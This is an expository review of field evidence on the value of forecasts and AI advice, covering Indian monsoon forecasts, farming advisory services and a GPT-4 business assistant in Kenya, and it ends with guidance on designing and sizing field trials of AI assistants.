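That cannot be the whole explanation, because farmers bid nearly as little for the insurance, which a neighbor could not share. The insurance paid up to $190 if the monsoon was at least 30 days late, but the average bid was $1.29. Even a 1 percent chance of the full payout would have been worth $1.90 on average. Less than 1 percent of the farmers had heard of rainfall insurance before, and many may have been short of cash just before planting. Willingness to pay depends on what people can afford and what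 they believe about the product, and beliefs about a new product can be badly wrong.

Coffee growers in Karnataka, the state west of Telangana, were willing to pay more for a more familiar kind of forecast. *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025) studied a service that phones farmers with a recorded forecast of rainfall over the next five days. Before the launch, farmers bid an average of 25.55 rupees per month (about $0.30) for the service, while delivering it to 50,000 farmers would cost about 8 rupees each. Farmers who had bid more were later more likely to answer most of the calls, so the bids reflected real interest.

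If the service charged that price, fewer farmers would sign up to share the cost. Surendra and colleagues calculate that the cost would rise to 15.69 rupees per farmer, reducing the margin from nearly 18 rupees to about 10. A free service would reach more people and cost less per person, but a government or donor would need to fund it.

### Demand follows luck as well as skill

The coffee growers made their bids before they had used the service. Once it was running, with more than 27,000 enrolled, the researchers could see how farmers reacted to wrong rain forecasts. Chance largely determined which farmers received one, so the errors worked much like a random experiment.

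After a false alarm, in which the service predicted rain and none fell, farmers were 15 percent less likely to answer the next forecast call, and also less likely to say they had recently relied on the forecasts. This response was measured in real use, whereas Roulston and Smith had to assume how villagers would respond to false alarms.

Farmers seem to have lost more confidence in the new service after a mistake than the mistake justified. The researchers also had 1,212 coffee farmers play games in which they earned money by using hypothetical forecasts. After a predicted event failed to happen, players became less likely to pick the more accurate of two forecasts. In the real service, even farmers who had heard the chance of rain as well as the amount answered less often after an apparent mistake. A dry week after a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain is weak evidence against the forecaster,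 since it should happen three times in ten.

The accuracy of a farmer's first forecasts mattered most. When they had been accurate, later errors reduced how often the farmer answered by 36 percent less. Two equally skilled services could therefore end up with quite different numbers of loyal users because one happened to start in a good month. Comparing advisers by how many users return would partly measure that luck.

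The drop was larger among farmers who disliked risk, had no working irrigation or grew the more weather-sensitive coffee variety. These farmers have a lot to lose from bad weather and probably the most to gain from a good forecast, so mistakes seem to most reduce the actual benefit of forecasts where the potential benefit is high.

Surendra and colleagues used extra calls explaining how to interpret probabilities to make farmers less discouraged by forecast errors. The calls helped, but farmers who received them answered 3 percent fewer calls overall, including calls from a separate farming advice service. The researchers suspect that the farmers were tired of getting calls.

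### Farming advice measured by survey and satellite

Farmers who get a forecast still have to work out what to do. Ama Krushi, a free phone service in the eastern state of Odisha, gives them recommendations. The nonprofit Precision Development (PxD) built it with the state government. It sends weekly recorded messages on topics from seed choice to storage, and farmers can record a question and hear an agronomist's answer within a few days.

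Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, recruited 13,675 rice farmers, 5,204 in 2021 and the rest in 2022, and randomly invited half of each group to join the service. They surveyed the 2021 group about both seasons. Invited farmers answered a little over half of the calls. They knew more about the recommended practices and used more of them than uninvited farmers did, but the improvements were small, at 0.05 to 0.1 standard deviations.

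The farmers' rice yield, the harvest per unit of land, was 1.74 percent higher than the comparison group's, and their total harvest was 4.12 percent higher. They were also less likely to lose part of their crop. The benefit seems to have depended on the weather. Where too much rain had left fields under water, the harvest was 9 percent higher, and where too little rain fell, severe crop losses were 21 percent less common. Where a river flooded suddenly early in the season, the advice made almost no difference, presumably because farmers could do little about the flood.

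The estimated effect on profit was positive but very imprecise. The researchers had calculated beforehand that measuring it well would take a survey sample roughly ten times as large. Studies that try to value advice in money may need very large samples, since even this trial, with thousands of farmers, was too small.

The survey had other weaknesses, since about 20 percent of the farmers dropped out and those who received the advice might have exaggerated their harvest out of gratitude. To check the survey results, the researchers recorded the boundaries of every farmer's main rice plot by GPS and estimated yields from satellite images. They trained the statistical model for these estimates on 1,247 plots where staff had cut and measured a sample of the crop.

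The satellite data showed no sign that dropouts or the choice of farmers had distorted the survey results, but they showed a higher yield in the first year and no effect in the second. Cole and colleagues traced the disagreement to the land area used to calculate survey yields. The two methods agreed when the calculation used the original GPS boundaries, but not when it used the area farmers said they had planted that season.

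Farmers' gratitude can't bias a satellite estimate, but the estimate can cover the wrong land if a farmer has since changed how much of the plot is planted. The survey had current areas, but farmers reported these themselves. The second-year rise in yield is therefore less certain than the survey alone would suggest. Total harvest may be the better outcome to measure here, because advice can affect how much land farmers plant as well as their yield.

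### The AI monsoon forecasts of 2025

In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states by text message. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how researchers tested how well six AI weather models predicted the date when continuous rain begins in a particular place. Aitken and colleagues then combined two of the models, Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS, with more than a century of Indian rainfall records.

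The researchers were unusually careful in choosing what to compare the forecast with. Meteorologists often compare a forecast with the historical record, but farmers can also see whether the rains have started. In one area, the chance that the monsoon will arrive in the week after June 26 is 9 percent based on the record alone, because it has usually arrived by then. If it hasn't arrived by June 26, the chance is 42 percent. An evaluator who assumed that farmers believed the chance was 9 percent would credit the forecast with information they already had.

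Against this tougher baseline, the AI models alone were not good enough to send to farmers more than a week ahead, but the combined forecast was. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, its Brier score at one week ahead was about 15 percent better than the baseline's, and it kept a smaller advantage out to four weeks. In 2025, the monsoon reached India early and then stalled for more than two weeks, and the forecasts predicted the stall.

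The forecasts covered 28 large areas, and in seven of them the rains began before the first message went out. Aitken and colleagues left the forecasts for these seven areas out of their accuracy scores, which is fair when judging the model. But a farmer cannot use a prediction of rain that has already come, so an estimate of how much the program improved decisions would have to include these areas and count the late messages as having no benefit.

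### Useful, wanted and not yet valued

Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025) reports that the ministry's phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar found that 31 to 52 percent of farmers had adjusted their planting decisions, mostly by changing when they prepared land or sowed. This is more informative than a satisfaction score because it measures what people did. But the percentages include no comparison with farmers who received no message. The rains stopped for weeks that year, and many farmers would have changed their plans just from seeing the weather. The ministry also collected the answers through its own call centers, and some farmers may have wanted to be polite about a government service.

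Approval was even higher in a 2024 pilot with 9.45 million farmers, which used the Potsdam forecast and IMD's rainfall forecasts. PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that 90 percent of surveyed farmers found the forecasts useful for planting decisions and 89 percent wanted more. The farmers were not rating the AI forecasts.

Google made the boldest claim. In *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*, Graham and Hoyer (2025) wrote that University of Chicago research had found that advance forecasts bring farmers "an almost doubling of their annual income." *The Hindu* repeated the claim in a story that the University of Chicago posted on its site.

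The research they describe, on an accurate forecast about a month ahead, matches the Telangana trial, which did not find that the forecast doubled income. Farmers without the forecast made an average of $971 from farming and $166 from other businesses, so doubling their income would have required a gain of more than $1,100. The estimated effects were −$213 on farm profit and +$27 on business profit, and the top of the 95 percent range for farm profit was a gain of only about $100. Farmers who received good news did no better on average, and the top of their range was a gain of about $610.

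A smaller version of the problem appears on a page from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. It reports that the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* credits AI-based forecasts in the same two Telangana districts with net savings of up to $560 per farmer. The trial's average was $184 and not statistically significant. The $560 may be the figure for one group of farmers, but a reader could easily take it for a typical result. The trial's forecast also came from Potsdam's statistical method, not from the AI models the ministry used in 2025.

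Even a correct figure from Telangana would not transfer directly to the 2025 program, which covered 13 other states. In Telangana, a trusted agricultural institute delivered the forecast in person with a sheet showing its record. In the 2025 program, the ministry sent text messages, which some farmers may not have read.

### Trials without results so far

A randomized trial in Odisha tested the 2025 forecasts. The state government could not phone everyone, so it randomly chose 57 administrative blocks to receive the forecasts as recorded calls. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a survey of 1,007 farmers in those blocks and 1,051 in other blocks. By July 2026, PxD had marked the trial as completed but had not posted any results.

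In *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025), farmers in the comparison blocks received the same forecasts by text message, so the results will show what a phone call adds to a text, not whether the forecasts themselves helped. If the trial finds no difference, the forecasts may have been useless, or the texts may have been enough. The main outcomes are whether farmers remembered the forecast, what and when they planted, and whether their crops were damaged. Harigaya registered the trial in October 2025, after the first survey in August, so the registration gives less protection than usual against choosing outcomes to fit the data.

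The 2024 pilot has a better design for measuring decision value. PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024* explains that 30 percent of farmers in some parts of Telangana, and 90 percent in others, were assigned to receive the monsoon forecast. Comparing these areas can show whether farmers share the forecast with neighbors, which would make a simple comparison of recipients and nonrecipients understate the benefit. Interviewers also visited about 2,500 farmers around harvest time to ask about income, consumption and household finances. PxD has not posted results from this trial either, and the trial tested the older forecasts.

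Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, reports that in May 2026 India's weather service introduced its own AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival for 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory. It updates them every Wednesday and gives probabilities up to four weeks ahead. For farmers in those blocks, a realistic comparison condition now includes a free AI forecast.

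## What field studies of forecasts and advice for firms found

Shops and shipping lines take in money every week, while farmers wait months for a harvest, so evaluators have more chances to see whether advice helped a firm. But profits also depend on customers and competitors, and they vary so much that the effect of even useful advice can be hard to detect. Some researchers have measured firms' profits directly, while others have inferred the value of information from losses, prices or output.

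### Storm warnings and El Niño forecasts

The US government established a national weather service in 1870, and its stations on the Great Lakes warned ships of storms. In the fall of 1883, the government closed nearly half of these stations because of budget cuts. *The Value of Weather Information Services for Nineteenth-Century Great Lakes Shipping* (Craft, 1998) used the closures to estimate what the warnings had been worth. The closures worked somewhat like an experiment because they were not a response to a change in the danger. The estimate still has to account for the weather, since a calm autumn would hide the harm from losing the warnings.

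A captain who sees a storm warning can stay in port. Craft inferred the value of such decisions from changes in the losses of ships and cargo, and in the price of shipping goods from Chicago to Buffalo. Prices matter because shipowners who lose fewer vessels can charge less, and competition may force them to, so their customers get some of the benefit. Counting the benefits to everyone, not just to shipowners, Craft estimated that spending on the weather service in its early years had a social rate of return of at least 60 percent.

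El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, affects the albacore tuna catch in the North Pacific, and forecasters can often predict it. In *Improving Climate Damage Estimates by Accounting for Adaptation*, Shrader (2021) separated the effect of the weather from the effect of expecting it by comparing how firms responded to forecasts with how they responded to actual conditions.

According to an abstract of an earlier version of the paper, on the American Economic Association's website, albacore firms offset more than 75 percent of the total effect of El Niño, mainly by choosing when to enter the fishery each season. For example, if an unexpected El Niño cut a boat's catch by 100 tons and an equally strong, correctly forecast one cut it by 25 tons, preparation would have offset 75 percent of the damage. The data were production records, so they show the firms' decisions and the effect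 on output more directly than the effect on profit.

The 75 percent is also not the decision value of the forecasts, because captains may have had their own signs of a coming El Niño and would then have prepared to some extent without a public forecast. Shrader identified the conditions under which public forecasts are a good measure of what firms privately believe. When those conditions hold, the method measures the value of anticipating El Niño, whatever the source of the knowledge.

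### Information about how other firms work

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. They told some of the startups how other firms had reorganized their work around AI, which prompted those startups to look for uses in more parts of the business. They found 44 percent more uses for AI than the rest. The information changed what the startups did, but the number of uses doesn't measure the benefit, because a firm can find many uses for AI that earn it nothing.

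Fang, Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, measured how generative AI affected sales, an outcome closer to payoff, in randomized experiments involving millions of users and products at an online retail platform. Sales are easy to measure because platforms record them automatically, but they can rise while profit falls. The AI also did not advise business owners, so the experiments could not show whether owners would choose well among its suggestions.

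### A GPT-4 adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial of AI advice to firms. In Kenya in 2023, the researchers randomly gave about half of 640 small business owners access to a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp. The owners ran businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms, clothing shops and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

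The researchers spent months writing the assistant's instructions. They told it to ask about the business, then offer three to five cheap, practical suggestions and explain how to carry out each one. Owners could reply with a suggestion's number to hear more about it. Almost nine in ten owners with access asked the assistant at least one question.

The other owners received links to business training guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers chose these guides because earlier studies had found that people seldom use them, and only one of the 640 owners later mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business. The guides served as a placebo. Both groups received a business tool and reminders to use it, so owners in both had similar reasons to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

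However, 38 percent of owners in the comparison group were already using ChatGPT at least once a week, according to the online appendix by Otis and colleagues. The researchers' later article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, states that 80 percent had never used a generative AI tool, which is inconsistent with the appendix. If the appendix is right, the trial measured what a specialized assistant added to any help the owners were already getting from ChatGPT.

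The researchers surveyed each owner three times before giving out the assistant and four times over about two months afterward. They combined the owners' self-reported weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index. After the assistant's introduction, monthly profit averaged 25,987 Kenyan shillings (roughly $160) in the group with the assistant and 25,699 in the comparison group.

Results differed between owners who had been doing well before the trial and those who had not, which the averages don't show. The table shows the estimates from a 2024 draft by Otis and colleagues, which gives their full ranges. "Low" and "high" performers are owners who scored below and above the median on the index before the trial.

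| Owners | Effect of access, in standard deviations | 95 percent range | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | – |
| Low performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| High performers | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |

In the published article, the loss for low performers is nearly 10 percent and the possible gain for high performers is over 15 percent.

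### How certain the split is

The loss among low performers is better established than the gain among high performers. Converted into percentages at the rates in the table, the range is a loss of about 3 to 13 percent for low performers, and a loss of about 2 percent to a gain of about 30 percent for high performers. A few very profitable businesses can change an average a lot, and most of them were in the high-performing half. After the researchers adjusted for testing several effects, the p-value was 0.02 for the low performers' loss and 0.09 for the high performers' gain.

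The firmest result is that the assistant's effect differed by owners' past performance. The gap between the two groups was 0.27 standard deviations in the draft, with a range from 0.06 to 0.48, and a little over 0.20 in the published article. Otis and colleagues had registered their plan to compare these groups before the first survey of results. They also planned to compare men with women, and frequent ChatGPT users with other owners, but found no clear differences in either comparison. The gap by past performance remained significant after they adjusted for making three comparisons.

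As in the monsoon trial, the effect did not show up in the average. That matters more here because some owners seem to have ended up worse off. The overall result also depended on where the researchers capped extreme profits and revenues. It was +0.05 with a cap at the 99th percentile and −0.01 with a cap at the 95th.

Profits were self-reported, which is a weakness but doesn't easily explain the split. Owners who wanted to please the researchers would have exaggerated their success, but low performers with the assistant reported doing worse. The timing of the surveys is a more serious concern. A price cut lowers profit at once, but the customers it attracts may take months to become regulars, so two months of surveys might include the initial loss and miss some of the later gain.

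### The same suggestions, different choices

Advice could help some owners more than others because they ask different questions, get different answers or use the answers differently. Otis and colleagues looked for evidence of each explanation in 4,810 messages from owners, the assistant's replies, and what the owners later wrote about changes to their businesses.

Low and high performers' questions looked similar. The median low performer sent nine messages and the median high performer eight, on similar topics. The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict an owner's group from their questions. It was right 49 percent of the time, slightly less often than if it had always predicted the larger group.

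The answers were similar too. The median owner in each group received 15 suggestions, and a model trained on the answers did no better than the one trained on the questions. With fewer than 300 owners to learn from, these models could have missed subtle differences, such as whether an owner mentioned a nearby competitor. But there is no sign of a difference large enough to explain the results.

Both groups acted on what they read. After accounting for the words in an owner's questions, the researchers found that a word in the assistant's answers to that owner was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in the owner's description of changes to the business. The two groups described different changes.

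| What owners wrote about changes to their business | Low performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned discounts or advertising, without the assistant | 41% | 55% |
| Effect of the assistant on that share | +12 points | −5 points (not significant) |
| Effect on the share who mentioned the assistant | +2 points (not significant) | +10 points |
| Effect on the number of unusual, business-specific words | None | About +21% |

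High performers described changes that suited their particular businesses. An internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner introduced a new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers. Low performers more often adopted advice that could apply to any business, such as lowering prices.

A price cut can raise revenue while lowering profit, so an owner who tracks only revenue might wrongly conclude that advice to cut prices had worked. Suppose a shop sells 100 items a week for $1 each and pays $0.80 for each one, for a profit of $20. The owner follows advice to cut the price by 10 percent and sells 20 percent more. Revenue rises from $100 to $108, but profit falls to $12 because the shop makes $0.10 on each item instead of $0.20. It would have to sell 200 items to get back to $20.

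Discounts and advertising cannot be bad for every business, though, because high performers without the assistant mentioned them about as often (55 percent) as low performers with it (53 percent). The explanation by Otis and colleagues therefore depends on these tactics suiting low performers' businesses less well than high performers', but nobody measured how any single change affected an owner's profit.

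This part of the research was also exploratory. In a draft dated February 2024, Otis and colleagues concluded from the same conversations that low performers did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. They later replaced that explanation with the one about choosing among suggestions. More evidence supports the newer explanation, but researchers who search a large body of text for an explanation can find more than one that seems to fit.

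It also isn't clear that low performers lacked judgment. An owner with no savings can cut prices immediately but can't buy game controllers to rent out. If money was the obstacle, a small loan might help more than better advice. The 2024 draft says the researchers do not know whether the owners' choices could be improved or whether the losses reflect deeper differences in skill or capability.

### Why choosing among suggestions makes value unequal

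Suppose an assistant gives three shopkeepers the same five suggestions, which would change each one's monthly profit by +$30, +$10, $0, −$10 and −$30. Each shopkeeper has time to try one. The first can tell which suggestion suits her shop and gains $30. The second picks at random and gains nothing on average. The third picks the most familiar idea, a price cut, and loses $30.

If a careful owner could have worked out which suggestion was best, the list has a potential value of $30 to each shopkeeper. Its realized value is $30 for the first, $0 for the second and −$30 for the third. All three act on one suggestion in five, so the third shopkeeper's problem is which advice she follows rather than how much. The car buyer who followed the assistant on the wrong cars had the same problem.

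If the assistant adds two bolder ideas, worth +$50 and −$50, the potential value rises to $50 and the first shopkeeper gains from the longer list. The second still gains nothing on average, and the third may lose more than before. A rater who sees only the lists might reasonably prefer the longer one.

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helped the weakest workers most. But those experiments used narrower tasks, such as writing a press release or answering a customer, where people could use much of the AI's text unchanged. Running a business leaves far more to the owner's judgment, so evaluators can't assume that results from writing tasks will carry over to business decisions.

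One remedy is to make the choice easier. In their MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article, the researchers suggest that assistants could use more of a business's own data and that organizations could add checklists or warnings about tactics that erode margins. Co-author David Holtz told Columbia Business School that some evidence supports adding human coaches. The assistant cost only a few dollars per owner, so the budget may have room for a coach. Holtz also said the project was "just a few tweaks away" from probably helping the overwhelming majority of people, but the trial tested none of these changes, so this is a hopeful guess.

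### What an older model can still show

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and current models are far more capable. They may identify when a shop's margin is too thin for a discount, or ask what the owner pays for stock before suggesting one. The losses of nearly 10 percent are therefore a poor predictor of how a current assistant would affect a struggling business, which might even benefit.

Some of the problem came from the assistant's design rather than the model. Its instructions required several easy suggestions in response to each question and left the owner to choose. It was also instructed to ask about the business, but in one conversation in the appendix, it asked a café owner about size, location and competition and then gave five general suggestions in the same message. A newer model with the same instructions might give better suggestions but still leave the hardest part of the decision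 to the owner. It would also have only the information the owner typed, unless someone connected it to the shop's accounts.

The comparison condition has also changed, because some owners would now use a free chatbot anyway. These owners may gain less from a special assistant, and their competitors may be getting the same advice.

### Newer evidence

Two registered trials should show whether the Kenyan results hold elsewhere. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Kampala that randomly gave half of the entrepreneurs a customized language model meant to help them understand their market and attract customers. The researchers are measuring business practices and performance in several rounds of surveys, so they may be able to connect what owners change with what they earn. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative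 AI on the Self-Employed* (2026) describes a trial in Tanzania that runs until the end of December 2026. It tests AI together with voice-based training, which could suit people who sell produce or street food and have little time to type.

Larger data sets exist, but they don't isolate the effect of AI advice. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*, reports on JPMorganChase Institute data covering 124,000 small businesses. Regular AI users made about $47,000 more in their first year, but firms at least eight years old saw no gain. Firms normally choose whether to use AI, and a young firm that is about to grow may be more likely to pay for it, so the $47,000 could partly reflect which firms choose AI. Regular use can also include many things besides asking for advice.

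### When one firm's gain is another's loss

One owner in the Kenyan trial ran a fast-food stall next to a minibus terminus and asked the assistant how to get ahead of the other stalls there. The assistant suggested a loyalty program, among other things. Suppose the program draws customers worth $10 a day away from a competing stall. The advice then has a private value of $10 a day to the owner, but its social value, which counts the gains and losses of everyone affected, is about zero, or negative after subtracting the cost of the loyalty cards.

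A trial can also exaggerate the private gain. If the researchers happened to assign one of these stalls to the assistant and the other to the comparison group, they would see profits of $60 and $40 and report a benefit of $20. That probably didn't happen often in Kenya, because the owners came from all over a country of more than 50 million people. But Otis and colleagues note in their appendix that owners in the trial may have taken business from competitors outside it, or lost business to them, and that the surveys could not detect this.

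Private losses can also overstate the harm to society. When the shop in the earlier example cut its price, its profit fell by $8. If the 20 extra sales came from a rival that charged $1 and had the same costs, the rival lost $4. Customers bought 120 items at $0.10 less than before and saved $12, the same amount the two shops lost together. The advice hurt the owner who asked for it, but the lost profit went to customers. Advertising is different, because posters use up paper and labor even if they only move customers from one shop to another.

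Other advice produces a gain without making anyone else worse off. An owner who finds a way to keep working during a blackout can serve people who would otherwise have gone without. The storm warnings on the Great Lakes also did this, since a ship that stayed in port saved its cargo without causing another ship to lose its own.

Because of these effects, an evaluator cannot simply multiply one advised firm's gain by the number of firms. Otis and colleagues suggest that if most businesses used AI, their practices might become more alike, which could increase price competition and lower profits. Good practices might also spread and leave many firms better off. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to offer the assistant to every business in some markets and none in others, and record what customers pay as well as what owners earn.

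## Designing a field trial of an AI assistant

In a field trial, people use an assistant for decisions in their own lives, and researchers compare their outcomes with those of a randomly assigned comparison group. The choice of comparison group and outcome can completely change the conclusion, as it did in the personal-advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues, mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

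The participants, who broadly matched the UK adult population, each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine kinds of conversation with GPT-4o. Eight were about a problem in the chosen area, and the ninth was only about hobbies. About 95 percent answered the follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

In the hobby group, 59.5 percent said they had followed advice, compared with 75.6 percent of the people with personal problems. Some of the hobby group had presumably tried a suggestion, but others may have been polite or counted something they would have done anyway. People with personal problems had the same reasons to say yes, so an evaluator shouldn't take these reports at face value and can attribute only the 16-point difference to the subject of the conversation.

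The advice did not leave people feeling better than a chat about hobbies did. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and social life into one well-being score. At the follow-up, the people who had discussed a problem scored 0.02 lower than the hobby group, with a 95 percent range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Between 6 and 8 percent of people in each group had developed symptoms that suggested depression or anxiety. Without the hobby group for comparison, these symptoms might have looked like harm from the advice.

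People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who had not, but this gap is not proof that the advice worked, because it was slightly larger in the hobby group (0.17 against 0.11). People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later. An evaluator should therefore use an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to the assistant, including those who never used it, with everyone assigned to the comparison condition.

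To measure whether the advice improved people's decisions, the researchers would have needed a tenth group that dealt with their problems as they normally would.

### Access, encouragement or version

The simplest design gives the assistant to a random half of the participants. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, did this with 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, that could appeal their property tax. Every household got a website with personalized information, filing instructions and evidence for an appeal. Half also got a chatbot on the site, and 78 percent of that half used it. Access to the chatbot raised the share who filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4 to 50.5 percent. Both groups had the website, so the 9.1-point difference is the effect of offering a chatbot on top of good written information. If the chatbot had no effect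 on households that didn't use it, its effect on those that did was about 11.7 points (9.1 ÷ 0.78).

An evaluator can't withhold an assistant that anyone can open in a browser, but can randomly choose some people to receive a demonstration or regular reminders. Suppose 60 percent of the encouraged group and 20 percent of the others use the assistant, and the encouraged group's average payoff is $8 higher. The encouragement persuaded 40 percent of people to use it, so the gain for each of them is $20:

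Effect on people who used it because of the encouragement = difference in payoff ÷ difference in use

This works only if the encouragement affects payoffs solely through use of the assistant. That assumption could fail in an Ethiopian trial of FarmerChat, an app that answers farming questions by text, voice or picture. The AEA RCT Registry (2026) lists the trial as *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*. In some villages, the researchers train government farming advisers to use the app. In others, they also encourage the advisers to sign up farmers, and a third set of villages gets neither. A trained adviser may give better advice in person, so farmers who never open the app could benefit too. The trial can still measure the effect of the whole program, but dividing that effect by farmers' use of the app would count non-users' gains as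 gains to users.

A developer may care more about which version of an assistant to release. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes a Nigerian trial in which all 1,680 maize-growing households get a chatbot. One group gets a version that recommends an amount of fertilizer and gives a single estimate of the return. The other three groups get a version that also explains how harvests and prices might vary, and two of those groups get a video or a game about risk as well. The researchers are measuring satisfaction and trust alongside fertilizer use, yield and profit margin, so they may be able to tell whether farmers prefer the version that leaves them better off.

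Comparing versions of an assistant can't show whether any of them is worth using. When Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o personal details about the user, the share of users who reported following its advice rose from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher than with the impersonal version. But people who got the personalized advice felt no better than the hobby group, which a developer who compared only the two versions would have missed and so reported a success.

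### Individuals, clinicians or villages

Randomizing individuals usually gives the most precise result for a given number of people. But people share advice, and if the comparison group hears it secondhand, the assistant will appear less useful than it is.

The trial in Kenyan clinics described earlier, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult, a tool built by Penda Health, which runs the clinics. AI Consult reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A clinician who learns something from a red alert can use it on the next patient, so the researchers randomized the 103 clinicians rather than their patients. Clinicians in the same building could still talk to each other, and a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some in the comparison group. Randomizing the 16 clinics would have reduced the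 sharing, but with only eight clinics on each side, one or two unusual ones could have determined the result.

The groups were also unevenly spread across the clinics. In one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. In another, the numbers were 90 and 585. This may be why the raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, while the odds of failure were 23 percent lower after adjusting for clinic and clinician. Randomizing separately within each clinic makes such imbalances less likely. The Ethiopian researchers randomized separately within each district.

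Farmers talk to their neighbors, so trials of farming assistants usually randomize villages. Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered a trial of the same app, there spelled Farmer.Chat, in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, with about five farmers in each. Staff install the app on farmers' phones in half of the villages. Farmers in half of the villages with the app and half of those without it also watch a video about a local farmer, meant to raise their aspirations. This design lets the researchers compare 300 villages with 300 others for each treatment. The trial covers two growing seasons and runs until March 2027.

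*Cultivating the Future*, a report by the app's developer, Digital Green, cites a 2025 survey in which 70 percent of farmers said they had applied the app's recommendations within 30 days. The company gives no comparable figure for farmers without the app, who also change what they do from season to season. The Kenyan trial can supply that figure, though it too will depend partly on what farmers say they did.

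### How many people

A trial that is too small will often miss a real benefit. With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5 percent if the assistant has no effect, and the 0.84 sets the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of size d, at 80 percent.

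Realistic effects can be small. The monsoon forecast in Telangana raised farmers' well-being by 0.06 standard deviations, and the best estimate for the Kenyan business assistant's average effect was 0.05.

| True effect on people who use the assistant | People per group if everyone with access uses it | People per group if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 1,570 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| 0.06 | 4,360 | 17,440 |

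When only half of the people with access use the assistant, the average effect across the group is half as large as it would be if everyone used it, and halving the effect size d quadruples the required sample size n. The same happens if 80 percent of the group with access use the assistant but 30 percent of the comparison group use something equally good, because the difference in use is again 50 percentage points. Because free chatbots are so common, use by the comparison group may be the more frequent problem.

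Measuring the outcome before the trial as well as after it reduces the number of participants needed. If r is the correlation between participants' scores before and after, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 cuts it roughly in half. Surveying participants several times afterward and averaging their scores also reduces the required sample, because a good or bad week affects the average less. If any two of these surveys have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four instead of using one reduces the required sample by 37.5 percent.

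Randomizing whole villages works against the evaluator, because neighbors share the same soil, weather and market. It multiplies the sample by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of people per village and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between villages. If ρ is 0.05, enrolling five farmers per village raises the required sample by 20 percent, and enrolling 50 raises it by 245 percent. Adding villages is therefore better than adding farmers to the same villages. Researchers in the Penda trial assumed a multiplier of 1.5 for about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of only about 0.006.

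Suppose an assistant improves its users' outcomes by 0.1 standard deviations, and half of the farmers with access use it. The trial starts with a requirement of 6,280 farmers per group. Adjusting for a baseline score with a correlation of 0.7 lowers this to about 3,200, and randomizing by village, with five farmers in each, raises it to about 3,840. If 10 percent of farmers drop out, the evaluator has to enroll about 4,270 per group, in roughly 850 villages.

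The Kenyan Farmer.Chat trial plans for 1,500 farmers on each side. With the same ρ and no baseline adjustment, it could reliably detect an average effect of about 0.11. If half of the farmers used the app, the effect on those users would have to be about 0.22 to be detected as reliably. Detecting whether the video makes the app more effective is harder, because the difference made by the video would have to be about twice the smallest detectable effect of the app itself.

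According to the calculation in its registration, the Ethiopian trial could detect a rise in farm revenue of about 21 percent with about 2,600 farmers. A 10 percent rise would matter a great deal to a poor family, but the trial would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The same calculation equates 0.17 standard deviations of fertilizer use with 3.5 percentage points, but for a yes-or-no measure on which 45 percent of farmers say yes, 0.17 standard deviations would be about 8.5 points. The researchers may have used the variation between villages instead of between farmers, and anyone judging the trial would need to know which.

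Total enrollment can also make a trial seem more precise than it is. Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 participants but only about 256 in the hobby group, so their comparison between problems and hobbies was about as precise as a trial with 455 people in each of two groups. Before baseline adjustment, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.19 standard deviations or more. The researchers improved on this by analyzing changes in each person's score, but they did not calculate the trial's power in advance. Their design was better suited to comparing versions of the AI, because each side of that comparison had about 1,000 people.

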